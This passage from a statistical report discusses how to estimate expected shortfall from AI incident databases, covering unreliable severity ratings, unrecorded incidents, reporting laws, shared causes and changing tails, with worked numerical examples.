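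Averaging ratings also gives a different result from averaging losses. Two incidents that cost $2 million each have an average rating of 3, and so do two that cost $20,000 and $5 billion, although the second pair's average loss is about $2.5 billion.

Adding more levels would not solve this. When each level covers losses about a hundred times as large as the one below, a rating is roughly a logarithm of the loss. Suppose the scale were fine enough to record the exact logarithm, and losses followed the Pareto law from the first section. The average logarithm within the worst share p would then be ln(VaR) + 1/a. Converting this back into money gives VaR × e^(1/a), while the true ES is VaR × a/(a − 1). At p = 5% and a = 1.5, the converted average is 14 times the smallest loss, while the true ES is 22 times. At a = 1.1, the figures are 38 and 168. When a is 1 or less, the true ES is infinite,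 but the average logarithm is still finite.

An open-ended top level makes the problem worse because it has no upper limit on the losses it includes. Under the Pareto law, losses above a threshold K average 3K when a is 1.5 and 11K when a is 1.1, and ten incidents in the top level could come from either distribution.

The severity ratings are also uncertain. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In a pilot study of ten incidents, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.31 on severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even a small error rate can greatly change the number of incidents at the highest level. If 1% of the 1,488 incidents rated below level 5 for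 direct financial harm belonged at level 5, that top level would have 25 incidents instead of ten.

### When the weights decide the answer

Some researchers turn ratings into numbers by giving each level a weight. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 75 automated-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Level | Weight | Incidents |
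|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

Negligible and minor incidents make up 96% of the total. The worst 4% consists of the three substantial incidents, so its average severity is 10, the weight the researchers chose for them. These three account for 17% of total weighted severity. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, which are closer to the spacing of the FutureTech scale, they would account for 88%.

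The researchers found no significant trend in the monthly number of incidents, but the weighted total rose by 0.011 points a month, which was close to statistical significance (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be shifting toward higher impact. This is weak evidence, partly because another regression in the same study did find a significant rise in the number of incidents.

The ratings are a more serious problem because they come from a field for national-security impact, which the researchers acknowledge is a poor proxy for physical harm. Allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software are rated substantial, while the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 are rated lower. An incident's effect on a straight-line trend depends on its weight and on how far it is from the middle of the period, and both crashes happened in the first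 half. Correcting these two ratings to severe, which has a weight of 50, would change the slope from +0.011 to about −0.006, turning the increase into a decrease.

### The case for ranks and the case for amounts

Giudici and colleagues argue for methods that use only the order of the ratings. Severity information in incident databases is often noisy or missing, sources assign scores inconsistently, and annotators disagree. Someone who can't put a figure on either of two incidents may still know which was worse. Ratings allow that comparison, but the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Ranks also work for harms with no natural unit, such as violations of civil rights.

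Their first measure gives a category a higher score when more of its incidents have high ratings. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest and environmental damage lowest. Their main measure is a version of the Gini index, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. It measures how unevenly a category's incidents are spread over the five levels, with direct, indirect and inferred harm combined. Environmental damage has the highest value, 0.4612, and malicious content has the lowest, 0.3592.

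That reversal occurs because the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread. If every incident were rated 1 for all three kinds of harm, the spread would be as uneven as possible and the formula would give 0.4619. Environmental damage comes very close to this value because almost all its ratings are negligible. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* noted that only one incident had a direct environmental rating above 1. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater absolute severity, but they also suggest that the highest-ranking categories may deserve closer examination. Their first measure is a better starting point for finding the worst harms.

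Alfi and Cone (2026) argue in *Mapping the unknown* that the costs of AI incidents should be measured. They write that no consistent system tracks these costs, and that companies' public filings give little idea of how often incidents happen or how severe they are. Their team at Oxford Economics worked with the technology company HCLTech on a template for recording direct and indirect costs in the US financial sector, but they have not yet tested it with people in the industry.

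Expected shortfall is an average of losses, so estimating it requires amounts that can be added up, not ratings such as "severe". Ratings still help identify incidents that deserve a closer look, and levels with reliable dollar limits contain some information about the tail. For example, suppose 1,000 incidents cost more than $1 million and one of those cost more than $100 million. Under the Pareto law, the ratio of the two counts is 100^a, where a is the tail index, so a is 1.5. If three incidents had cost more than $100 million, a would be about 1.26. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few ratings near the top, where errors distort it most.

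### Ranges for missing and disputed losses

An analyst who can't find an exact amount can often find a lower and an upper limit. Mengesha and colleagues use an LLM to estimate these limits for the number of people or events harmed. From each entry's title and description, the LLM classifies whether the entry matches the question and outputs a lower and an upper number, with reasons. The program then adds up the numbers for the matching entries. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, 21 AIID entries gave a total of 23 to 970,166 victims, an average of about one victim per entry at the low end and 46,000 at the high end.

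The researchers treat database figures as a lower bound on total harm, which is valid as long as duplicates and composite narratives don't inflate them. For chatbots and self-harm, two composite narratives accounted for nearly all of the 2025 count of 10,014 to 110,025. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. On a severity list, an entry like that would be the largest incident by far, even though it describes many separate conversations.

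A lower bound on the total is also not a lower bound on the ES, because adding small incidents that the database missed raises the total but lowers the average of the worst share. If the invented list had twenty more losses under $10,000, the worst 10% would be four incidents instead of two, and the ES would fall from $90,000 to $63,000.

Ranges for the individual losses are more useful. Raising one loss can never lower the empirical ES, so an analyst can calculate the ES once with every loss at its lower limit and once with every loss at its upper limit. The ES for the true amounts must lie between the two results. Suppose the company that suffered the $120,000 loss claims $300,000 in court, while the developer admits to $50,000. The ES is then between $55,000 and $180,000. This range covers only the dispute over one amount, not the error from having just twenty incidents.

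The analyst also has to decide how to handle incidents with no recorded amount. Suppose ten more incidents belong on the invented list, but nobody has reported what they cost. Leaving them out gives an ES of $90,000 and assumes that their losses would have looked like those of the other twenty. Entering them as zero assumes that they caused no loss and gives an ES of $73,000, because the worst 10% is now three incidents instead of two. If the reports show that each missing loss was below $10,000, $73,000 is correct for the list. If they give no upper limit, the ES has no upper limit either until the analyst adds information from elsewhere.

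Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts about an incident may be impossible to obtain, even where the law requires companies to report. One of the classification systems in the AIID labels each finding as known or potential, so that editors can upgrade or downgrade it as evidence comes in. A loss list can similarly give a source for each amount and mark it as a court finding, a company's own figure, a claimant's demand or the analyst's estimate. Anyone who doubts the largest loss can then replace it and recalculate the ES.

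## Correcting for incidents that were never recorded

An analyst can put a range around a disputed loss only if the incident was recorded. Unlike a bank's trading series, an incident database includes only what somebody noticed and published. The recording probability is the chance that an incident of a given size enters the database. If it were the same for every incident, the database would be a small but representative sample, and only the plug-in bias would remain. If it depends on the size of the loss, the recorded losses follow a different distribution from the losses across all incidents.

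### When larger losses are easier to notice

Under the Pareto law P(X > x) = x^(−a), the relative frequency of losses close to x is a·x^(−a−1). Let the recording probability be k·x^d, where k is the chance for the smallest loss and d determines how fast the chance rises with size. The relative frequency of recorded losses close to x is then the product

a·x^(−a−1) × k·x^d = a·k·x^(−(a−d)−1).

Apart from a constant factor, this is a Pareto law with tail index a − d, so recorded losses have a heavier tail than losses overall. The constant k affects how many incidents enter the database but not how their losses are distributed. This holds only while k·x^d is below one. Larger losses are all recorded, so their tail index is a again.

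In the earlier example, losses follow a power law with a = 1.5 and a smallest loss of $10,000. If the probability of recording a loss is min(1, 0.1·x^0.3), where x is the loss divided by $10,000, a $10,000 loss has a 10% chance of entering the database, a $100,000 loss 20% and a $1 million loss 40%. The chance reaches 100% at about $21.5 million. Below that size, the recorded losses have a tail index of 1.2.

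Integrating the product, 0.15 × ∫ x^(−2.2) dx, gives the share of incidents in the database, which is 0.15/1.2 = 0.125, or one in eight. Losses above $21.5 million barely change this share. Multiplying the product by x before integrating gives the average recorded loss across all incidents, counting unrecorded ones as zero. Losses below $21.5 million contribute 0.588 units to this average and larger ones contribute 0.065, for a total of 0.653. The true average loss is 3 units, so the database contains about 22% of the total loss. Dividing 0.653 by 0.125 gives a mean loss of about 5.2 units among recorded incidents.

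For 1,000 incidents, the expected figures are as follows.

| | All incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 125 |
| Total loss | $30 million | $6.5 million |
| Average loss | $30,000 | $52,000 |
| VaR (5%) | $74,000 | $121,000 |
| ES (5%) | $221,000 | $573,000 |

Estimates based only on the recorded incidents put average severity too high and total cost too low. An insurer that took both frequency and severity from this database would set aside too much for a single bad incident but charge less than a quarter of what all the incidents cost.

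For a short list, selective recording raises the estimate and so counteracts the plug-in bias, which lowers it. With twenty recorded losses, the median ES estimate at p = 5% is $167,000. That is closer to the true $221,000 than the $95,000 median for an unselected list, but still 24% too low. Selection also raises the average estimate from $198,500 to about $520,000, more than twice the true value. As more incidents enter the database, the plug-in bias fades and the estimates approach $573,000, so a longer record can make the estimate less accurate.

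Fitting a curve doesn't by itself correct for unrecorded incidents. A Pareto law fitted to a long record of this kind would have a tail index of about 1.2 and an expected shortfall (ES) of about $730,000.

### When large losses stay private

Large losses may also be the ones that never become public. A company that loses $5 million to a faulty coding tool may settle confidentially with the developer, dispute the amount for years, or discover the damage long after it occurred.

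If the recording probability falls with size as x^(−0.3), the same algebra gives the recorded losses a tail index of 1.8. Although the database now includes five incidents in six, the ES of the recorded losses is only $119,000. The plug-in bias adds to the error, and the median estimate from twenty recorded losses is $65,000, or 71% too low. A database can therefore overstate the ES with one incident in eight recorded and understate it with five in six. The direction of the error depends on whether the recording probability rises or falls with the size of the loss, which can't be determined from the overall share of missing incidents.

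Delayed settlements have a similar but temporary effect. A list of settled amounts omits any loss still before a court, and omitting the largest loss from the invented list nearly halves the ES.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger AI incidents are more likely to be recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm. The preference for dramatic events suggests that recording becomes more likely with size. But a diffuse harm can be very large in total without producing an event for a journalist to report. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in their own set of 499 incidents, since harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in databases that define an incident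 as a single event. Paeth and colleagues add that some harms to society may be impossible to observe in any one person.

Missing records probably bias severity estimates in different directions for different kinds of incident. A crash on a public road has witnesses, but a company whose coding tool deletes its data may have no reason to tell anyone.

### A known reporting threshold

A record is easiest to correct when it includes every loss above a known threshold u and none below it. The analyst fits the curve with a truncated likelihood, which divides the probability density of each recorded loss by P(X > u), the chance that a loss exceeds u. For the Pareto law, the best-fitting tail index is the number of recorded losses divided by the sum of ln(x/u) over those losses, where x is the size of each loss.

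Suppose the invented list included only losses above $20,000. Seven would remain: $21,000, $24,000, $27,000, $32,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000. An analyst who doesn't know about the threshold and still takes $10,000 as the smallest possible loss gets a = 7/9.44, or 0.74, which is below 1, so the estimated ES is infinite. Using $20,000 as the minimum instead gives a = 7/4.58, or 1.53, close to the 1.52 from the full list. The ES at 10% is then $131,000, compared with $132,000 from all twenty losses.

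The fit can also be used to estimate how many incidents are missing. Under this law, 35% of losses exceed $20,000, so seven recorded losses imply about twenty incidents in total, which is the correct number. A match this close is partly luck, because a tail index estimated from seven losses has a standard error of about 0.6.

The correction assumes that the recording threshold is sharp and that the same Pareto law holds below $20,000, where there are no data. An analyst who doubts the second assumption can still estimate the ES for losses above $20,000. If the Pareto law were right, the worst 10% of those losses would be only the worst 3.5% of all incidents, so the report should state whether its percentage refers to all incidents or only to those above $20,000.

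### Weighting the recorded incidents

If the probability that an incident is recorded varies with its size, and the analyst knows that probability, each recorded incident can be given a weight of one divided by its recording probability to account for similar incidents that are missing. An incident with a 20% chance of entering the database therefore counts as five. The ES is then the weighted average loss across the worst incidents that make up the chosen share of the total weight.

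With the rising recording probability from the first example, a $10,000 loss on the invented list counts as ten incidents and the $120,000 loss as 4.7. The twenty losses then represent about 167 incidents with a total cost of $3.56 million, seven times the recorded $500,000. The worst 10% of the weight contains the two largest losses and most of the third, and the ES falls from $90,000 to about $70,000. With the falling recording probability, x^(−0.3), the largest loss gets the largest weight and the ES rises to about $111,000. Both calculations use the same recorded losses, so the $41,000 difference comes entirely from the assumption about recording.

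Weighting can't account for a type of incident that has no chance of entering the database. It also can't add a loss larger than any in the database, so the plug-in bias remains. When large losses are the hardest to find, the few that became public get the most weight, so the estimate depends even more on them.

### A threshold that nobody can observe

The probability that an incident was recorded is usually unknown. Banks have faced the same problem with operational losses, which result from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) draws on two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, which vendors compiled from public sources such as news reports, court filings and company filings with the US securities regulator.

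The two databases recorded very similar losses in the United States. In both, the median loss was $6 million and a quarter of losses exceeded $17 million. The largest 5% of losses started at $88 million in one and $93 million in the other. Since the vendors drew on similar sources, the similarity is weak evidence that either database was complete.

The tail index implied by these figures rises with the size of the loss, which is a sign of selective reporting. Under a single Pareto law starting at $1 million, the index would be the same between any two of the amounts. Using the $88 million figure, it is about 0.39 between $1 million and the median, 0.67 between the median and $17 million, and 0.98 between $17 million and $88 million. A recording probability that rises and then levels off would produce this pattern, because the d subtracted from a shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches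 one. All three values are below 1, so taken at face value they would imply an infinite ES.

The researchers' model gives every loss its own hidden threshold and assumes that the loss becomes public only if it exceeds that threshold. They treat the thresholds as random and independent of the losses. The recording probability for a loss of size x is then G(x), the chance that the threshold is below x. If f(x) describes the relative frequency of all losses, the recorded losses follow

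f(x) × G(x) / ∫ f(x) × G(x) dx.

This is the same product as before, divided by the share of losses that become public. For f, they assume that the amount by which the logarithm of a loss exceeds the logarithm of $1 million has an exponential distribution. This is equivalent to assuming that losses above $1 million follow a Pareto distribution. They recover the underlying distribution by fitting the whole expression to the recorded amounts.

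de Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that reporting bias was significant and that correcting for it significantly reduced the estimated capital requirement. Even after the correction, the capital a bank needed for operational losses would often exceed its capital for market losses. The corrected estimates were consistent with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some large international banks were setting aside.

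However, the model's structure means the correction can only lower the estimate, and the data determine only by how much. The chance that a threshold is below x can't fall as x rises, so the model allows larger losses to be more visible but never less. If banks settled their worst losses in private, the correction would move the estimate further from the truth.

The model also works only if the recording probability levels off within the range of the data. Where it is still rising as x^d, recorded losses follow a Pareto law with index a − d, and no amount of data from that range can separate a from d. In the earlier example, a = 1.5 with d = 0.3 gives the same distribution of recorded losses as a = 1.2 with no selection, up to $21.5 million. Only about one recorded loss in 12,500 is that large, so a list of twenty AI incidents would contain almost no information about which case is true.

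Even a visible bend doesn't prove that incidents are missing, because a lognormal distribution, whose tail index rises with the size of the loss, can produce the same bend in a complete record. The researchers rule this out by assuming that losses above $1 million follow a Pareto law. They base this assumption on a theorem about losses over high thresholds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that $1 million is high enough.

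Some of their other decisions are also useful for AI incidents. They excluded unsettled litigation and estimated amounts, which makes the figures more reliable but delays the entry of losses still in court. They also left out losses outside the United States, partly because the vendors may have collected them differently. These losses were about twice as large as domestic ones at each point they compared. Under a Pareto law, a database that picked up foreign losses only above twice the domestic threshold would show the same twofold difference even if foreign losses were no worse. An English-language database of AI incidents could have the same problem.

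Business disruption and system failure, the category of bank loss closest to a software fault, had among the fewest recorded losses. The researchers suggest that such losses may be rare, but that banks may also seldom disclose them, or may disclose the event without the amount.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Where the law requires incidents to be reported, analysts could use a known rule instead of guessing the probability that an incident was recorded. The main laws differ in whom they cover and when they apply.

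| Law | Who must report | Incidents covered | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
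| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since August 2, 2026, but most high-risk rules start later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2, 2025 |

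The scope of the two state laws follows Mengesha and colleagues, and the laws' deadlines and dates come from *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Under the Pareto law with a = 1.5 and a smallest loss of $10,000, only one incident in about 32 million would cost more than $1 billion. A register with that threshold would contain almost no ordinary software faults. Security breaches and loss of control could still add cases, but those are different kinds of incident and belong on separate lists.

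Article 73 covers less harmful incidents, but few reports are likely until the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk take effect. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed those rules without changing the article's own start date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the register will miss many older systems.

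Even then, the register won't have a single reporting threshold. Article 73, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines reportable incidents by type of harm and sets no minimum loss. For medical devices, and for some providers that already report under equivalent EU laws, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Other harms from those systems are recorded in other registers, if at all. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not issued a final version by July 2026.

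The duty to report incidents already applies to general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

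None of these laws would by itself produce a list of losses. Article 73 doesn't require providers to state an amount of money, and a report due within 15 days will often come before anyone knows the full cost. A provider may file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, so an analyst would need the later version. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU rules nor the two state laws require authorities to publish the reports. Unless authorities publish them, outside analysts will continue to depend largely on the news.

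Regulators could still help by publishing counts, which would not identify any company. Suppose a regulator held reports of 40 incidents that each cost more than $1 million, and 16 of them also appeared in a public database. The probability that the database records an incident of that size and kind would be about 40%. A similar count for incidents that cost between $100,000 and $1 million would show whether the probability rises or falls with size. The estimate would apply only to incidents that companies must report by law, and it would be too high if companies tended not to report the same incidents that journalists miss.

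## Allowing for shared causes and changing use

The calculations so far treated twenty losses as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even a complete list of AI incidents may give less information than twenty such draws would. Several incidents may come from the same flaw in one company's model, which would leave fewer than twenty independent losses. The systems also change from year to year, so older losses may follow a different distribution from the next loss.

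### Shared causes and the effective sample size

Suppose twenty incidents fall into four groups of five, and the incidents in each group share a model, a vendor or an attack method. They have different dates and victims, so they remain separate entries, but losses in the same group tend to be large or small together. Let r be the correlation between two losses in the same group, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. If a single loss has variance s², the sum of m losses in one group has variance m × s² × (1 + (m − 1)r). Adding up the independent groups and dividing by n², where n is the number of incidents, gives

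variance of the mean = (s²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

For n independent losses, the variance would be s²/n. The grouped list therefore estimates the mean only as precisely as a smaller number of independent losses would. That number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

With twenty incidents in four groups of five and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 20/4.2, or about 4.8. More incidents from the same four causes barely increase it. Even a thousand incidents, in four groups of 250, have an effective sample size of only 5.0. Adding five incidents from a fifth cause to the original twenty raises the effective sample size to 6.0.

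The formula is only a rough guide for tails. It describes the precision of a mean and requires a finite variance, which a Pareto law with a tail index of 2 or less doesn't have. It also uses one correlation for losses of every size, although extreme losses can be more or less correlated than ordinary ones. Five companies hit by the same software bug might have similar repair costs, except for one that lost all its data because it had no backups, a circumstance specific to that company. Conversely, customers of one vendor might usually have unrelated losses, but a rare outage could hit all of them hard at once.

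Shared causes also increase the downward bias of the empirical ES, which the formula leaves out. For example, if losses follow the Pareto law with a = 1.5 and a smallest loss of $10,000, and all five incidents in each group cost the same, the estimate at p = 5% is the largest of twenty losses, only four of which are independent.

| True ES: $221,000 | Twenty independent losses | Four groups of five equal losses |
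|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | $198,500 | $69,000 |
| Median estimate | $95,000 | $34,000 |
| Estimates below the truth | 82% | 96% |

Real groups would fall between the two columns. A shared cause may also affect only how many incidents occur. If one flaw triggers five incidents in a month but the size of each loss depends on the victim, the frequency estimate becomes less reliable while the severity estimate hardly changes.

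### Evidence from overlapping bank returns

Banks deliberately create dependent records. Their capital rules use losses over ten days, and a year of 250 trading days contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. Banks therefore move the ten-day window forward one day at a time. This produces about 250 returns a year, but neighboring returns share nine of their ten days.

Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, measured how this affects the ES at p = 2.5%. They simulated a million samples of 250 returns from each of several distributions, once as single-day returns and once as overlapping ten-day sums, and applied six estimators that banks use. They also calculated the tail level that each reserve covers, meaning the tail probability at which the ES of the next loss minus the reserve is zero. A reserve equal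 to the true ES covers 2.5%. A higher figure means the reserve is too small, because it matches only the average of a larger share of outcomes, which includes milder losses.

For normally distributed returns, the empirical estimator gave these results.

| | Independent one-day returns | Overlapping ten-day returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | −1.4% | −6.7% |
| Median bias | −1.7% | −8.0% |
| Extra reserve needed (risk bias, as a share of true ES) | 3.2% | 14.4% |
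| Estimates more than 5% too low | 35% | 57% |
| Tail level covered | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The normal case isolates the effect of dependence because a sum of normal returns is also normal. With other distributions, adding up ten daily returns also changes the shape of the distribution, so the comparison mixes two effects. In the normal case, the ES estimate from 250 overlapping returns varied as much as one from about 57 independent returns. This smaller effective sample size also explains most of the bias, because 57 independent normal returns would give a mean bias of about −6.5%, close to the −6.7% in the simulation.

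The downward shift was larger for heavier tails. With overlapping samples, the median of the six estimators' mean biases ranged from about −5% for normal returns to −19% for a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/3. Dependence also lowered the estimates when samples did not overlap. In a model that alternates between calm and turbulent periods, the empirical estimator had a mean bias of −10.7% with one-day returns.

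Aichele and colleagues then used market data up to 2025 on 99 stock portfolios and twelve series such as interest rates, exchange rates and oil prices. Each day they estimated the ES from the previous 250 returns and compared it with the returns that followed. Across the twelve series, the median tail level covered by the empirical estimator was 4.0% for one-day returns and 8.0% for overlapping ten-day returns. The level roughly doubled in this way for all six estimators. Comparing ES with VaR would not have revealed the problem, because both estimates were too low and their median ratio therefore stayed at about 0.95. Agreement between two estimates from the same data is thus weak evidence that either is right.

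The direction of this result applies to AI incidents, because shared causes also leave fewer independent large losses, but the doubling does not. The doubling comes from using overlapping returns, which share nine days in ten by construction, and in the market data it also reflects changes in volatility and in the shape of the distribution. The nearest equivalent to this overlap in an incident database is one event split across several entries. The model with calm and turbulent periods fits separate incidents better, since a new attack method may cause a run of large losses until defenses improve.

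An analyst who can't estimate r can still check how much the result depends on one cause by leaving out each group in turn. Suppose the $60,000 and $120,000 losses on the invented list, and three losses under $30,000, involved the same vendor. Without that vendor, the worst 10% of the remaining fifteen incidents is 1.5 incidents, and the ES falls from $90,000 to about $37,000. Leaving out any other group of five raises it to $100,000. The $90,000 estimate therefore depends mostly on one vendor, which a reader could not tell from the number of incidents.

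### More use or more harm per use

As use grows, incidents become more frequent, and the largest loss of the year tends to rise even if the ES of a single incident stays the same. Under the Pareto law with a = 1.5, the median largest loss is about $53,000 in a year with eight incidents and $238,000 in a year with eighty.

To separate growth in use from growth in danger, an analyst needs to estimate exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. They prefer direct measurement from an authoritative source, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. When there is an estimate, dividing the harm by the exposure shows whether each use has become more or less dangerous.

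For driverless cars in the United States, the researchers found 537 crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They interpolated an industry association's totals to get about 57 million miles driven in 2024. Those totals stopped in May 2025, so they extended them using mileage announcements from Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo accounted for 49% of the miles in the industry figures and 68% of the crash reports, and the researchers used the average of these shares to estimate 187 million miles for 2025. On these estimates, the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. A share of crashes is a questionable substitute for a share of miles, but the rate still falls if either share is used alone, to between about 4.4 and 7.5.

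The researchers' chatbot estimate is based on weaker evidence. They estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures on its own responses to every company's chatbots, so the fall in the share comes entirely from one company's data. They drew no conclusion about deepfake investment scams because scammers don't report how many people they approach.

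Abraham and colleagues also compared their driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database with the miles that companies must report to California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat. Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 each month, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The database was a poor guide to when crashes happened, since its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions that companies must report to California.

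In their deepfake analysis, by contrast, they found an upward shift in incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. They measured availability by how many users had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak substitute for actual use.

All these rates describe frequency. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures for all investment fraud that allow a rough comparison with severity. Complaints rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and total losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,000, so the higher total came from more complaints. The worst losses may still have grown, because many small new cases can lower the average while the tail gets heavier.

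### How pooling can hide a heavier recent tail

Severity can rise as systems gain abilities and autonomy. An agent that can delete a database may cause a larger loss than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about one. Safeguards, often added in response to earlier incidents, can reduce severity. According to Abraham and colleagues, Uber suspended all its driverless operations after the fatal crash in 2018, and Cruise left the market after an incident in October 2023.

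Suppose 80% of the incidents in a long record are old and follow a Pareto law with a = 2, while the recent 20% follow one with a = 1.2. The smallest loss is $10,000 in both periods. With $10,000 as the unit, the chance that an incident from the pooled record costs more than x is

P(X > x) = 0.8 × x^(−2) + 0.2 × x^(−1.2).

This chance is 5% at about 5.66 units, or $57,000, and each period contributes half of the losses above that size. The share from recent incidents rises with loss size. They make up a fifth of the record but about 91% of the losses above $1 million.

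| Distribution | ES (5%) |
|---|---|
| Old incidents | $89,000 |
| Recent incidents | $728,000 |
| Pooled record | $226,000 |
| Single Pareto law fitted to the pooled record | $126,000 |

If future incidents resemble the recent ones, the pooled figure is less than a third of the correct ES. The fitted law underestimates it further, because the fit depends mostly on the many small and medium losses, which come mainly from the older period. Its tail index is about 1.76, which matches neither period. If safeguards had made recent incidents milder, pooling would overstate the ES.

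### Keeping or dropping old incidents

Dropping the old incidents can make the estimate from a short list worse. With sixteen old and four recent incidents from these distributions, the median estimate at p = 5% is about $73,000, compared with a true value of $728,000. With only the four recent incidents, it falls to about $46,000. In both cases the estimate is the largest loss on the list, which removing incidents can never raise.

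The balance changes as the record grows, because the pooled estimate settles at $226,000 as the analyst adds incidents in the same proportions, while the estimate from recent incidents alone approaches $728,000. When the record is short, it is safer to report both estimates and treat neither as an upper limit.

Keeping old incidents is also easier to justify when every loss has changed by the same factor. If companies now store twice as much valuable data and every loss has doubled, the analyst can keep the old losses after doubling them. The tail index stays the same and the ES doubles. A change in the tail index is harder to handle because it affects large losses much more than small ones.

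The fact that a fault has been fixed is a weak reason to exclude the incident it caused from the data, especially if that incident was the largest. The fix may prevent the same bug from deleting another company's data, but a different bug could do the same damage. An analyst who excludes an incident should be able to explain why no current system could cause a similar loss, and should apply the same test to small losses as to large ones.

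### What a time-varying tail model needs

A more ambitious approach lets the shape parameter ξ change over time. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, estimate it at each date from losses in a surrounding window, giving more weight to those closest in time. Their estimate is

ξ = Σ w × ln(x/q) / Σ w,

where the sums cover the losses x in the window that exceed a high threshold q, and w is the weight for each loss. With equal weights, this is one divided by the earlier estimate of the tail index a, with q as the smallest loss.

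The same threshold must apply to every loss in the window. Otherwise, a general rise in losses can look like a change in the tail. Li and Peng tested this with 9,000 simulated losses. They held ξ at 0.25 throughout but doubled the size of the losses for a tenth of the period. A version with a separate threshold for each date gave estimates of ξ as low as 0.15 around the doubling, while their version stayed within 0.03 of the true value.

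The method assumes that the tail changes smoothly and that the dependence between losses fades quickly with time. A new model release could change the losses abruptly, and the estimate would spread that change across the whole window. The method also needs a lot of data. Li and Peng recommend settings that leave the equivalent of 20 to 40 losses above the threshold in each window. If the threshold marks the largest tenth of losses, each window needs 200 to 400 incidents of one kind.

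Even with large samples, the test for changes in ξ often misses substantial ones. In simulations where ξ jumped from 0.3 to 0.5 halfway through, the test detected the jump in 56% of samples with 1,000 observations and 63% with 2,000. Under a Pareto law with a fixed smallest loss, such a jump would make the ES at 5% about two and a half times as large. When ξ is constant, the test should give a false alarm in 5% of samples, but it did so in 13% to 14% when large losses came in clusters. AI incidents with shared causes could produce similar false alarms.

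They also applied the method to 9,179 daily losses on the S&P 500 stock index between 1990 and 2026. Simple estimates of ξ from rolling 500-day windows ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, while theirs ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The test could not reject a constant ξ for the original losses, but it did after they adjusted the losses for changing volatility.

Their estimates of extreme losses moved mainly because of changes in the threshold, which tracks the general size of large losses, and less because of changes in ξ. This suggests that an analyst with few incidents could hold the tail index fixed and update only the general level, but doing so in the pooled example would give an estimate that is much too low. The median loss there rises by 26% between the two periods, and scaling up the old incidents by that amount would give an ES of about $113,000, compared with the true $728,000 for recent incidents.

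## Choosing an estimator and correcting its bias

After deciding which losses belong on the list and how many separate causes lie behind them, the analyst has to choose a formula for the ES. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat losses larger than any on record. A weighted average of the largest recorded losses assumes little about those larger losses, while a fitted curve assumes a specific shape for their distribution. Stronger assumptions can remove more of the downward bias, but they also make the estimate depend on things that a short list can't confirm.

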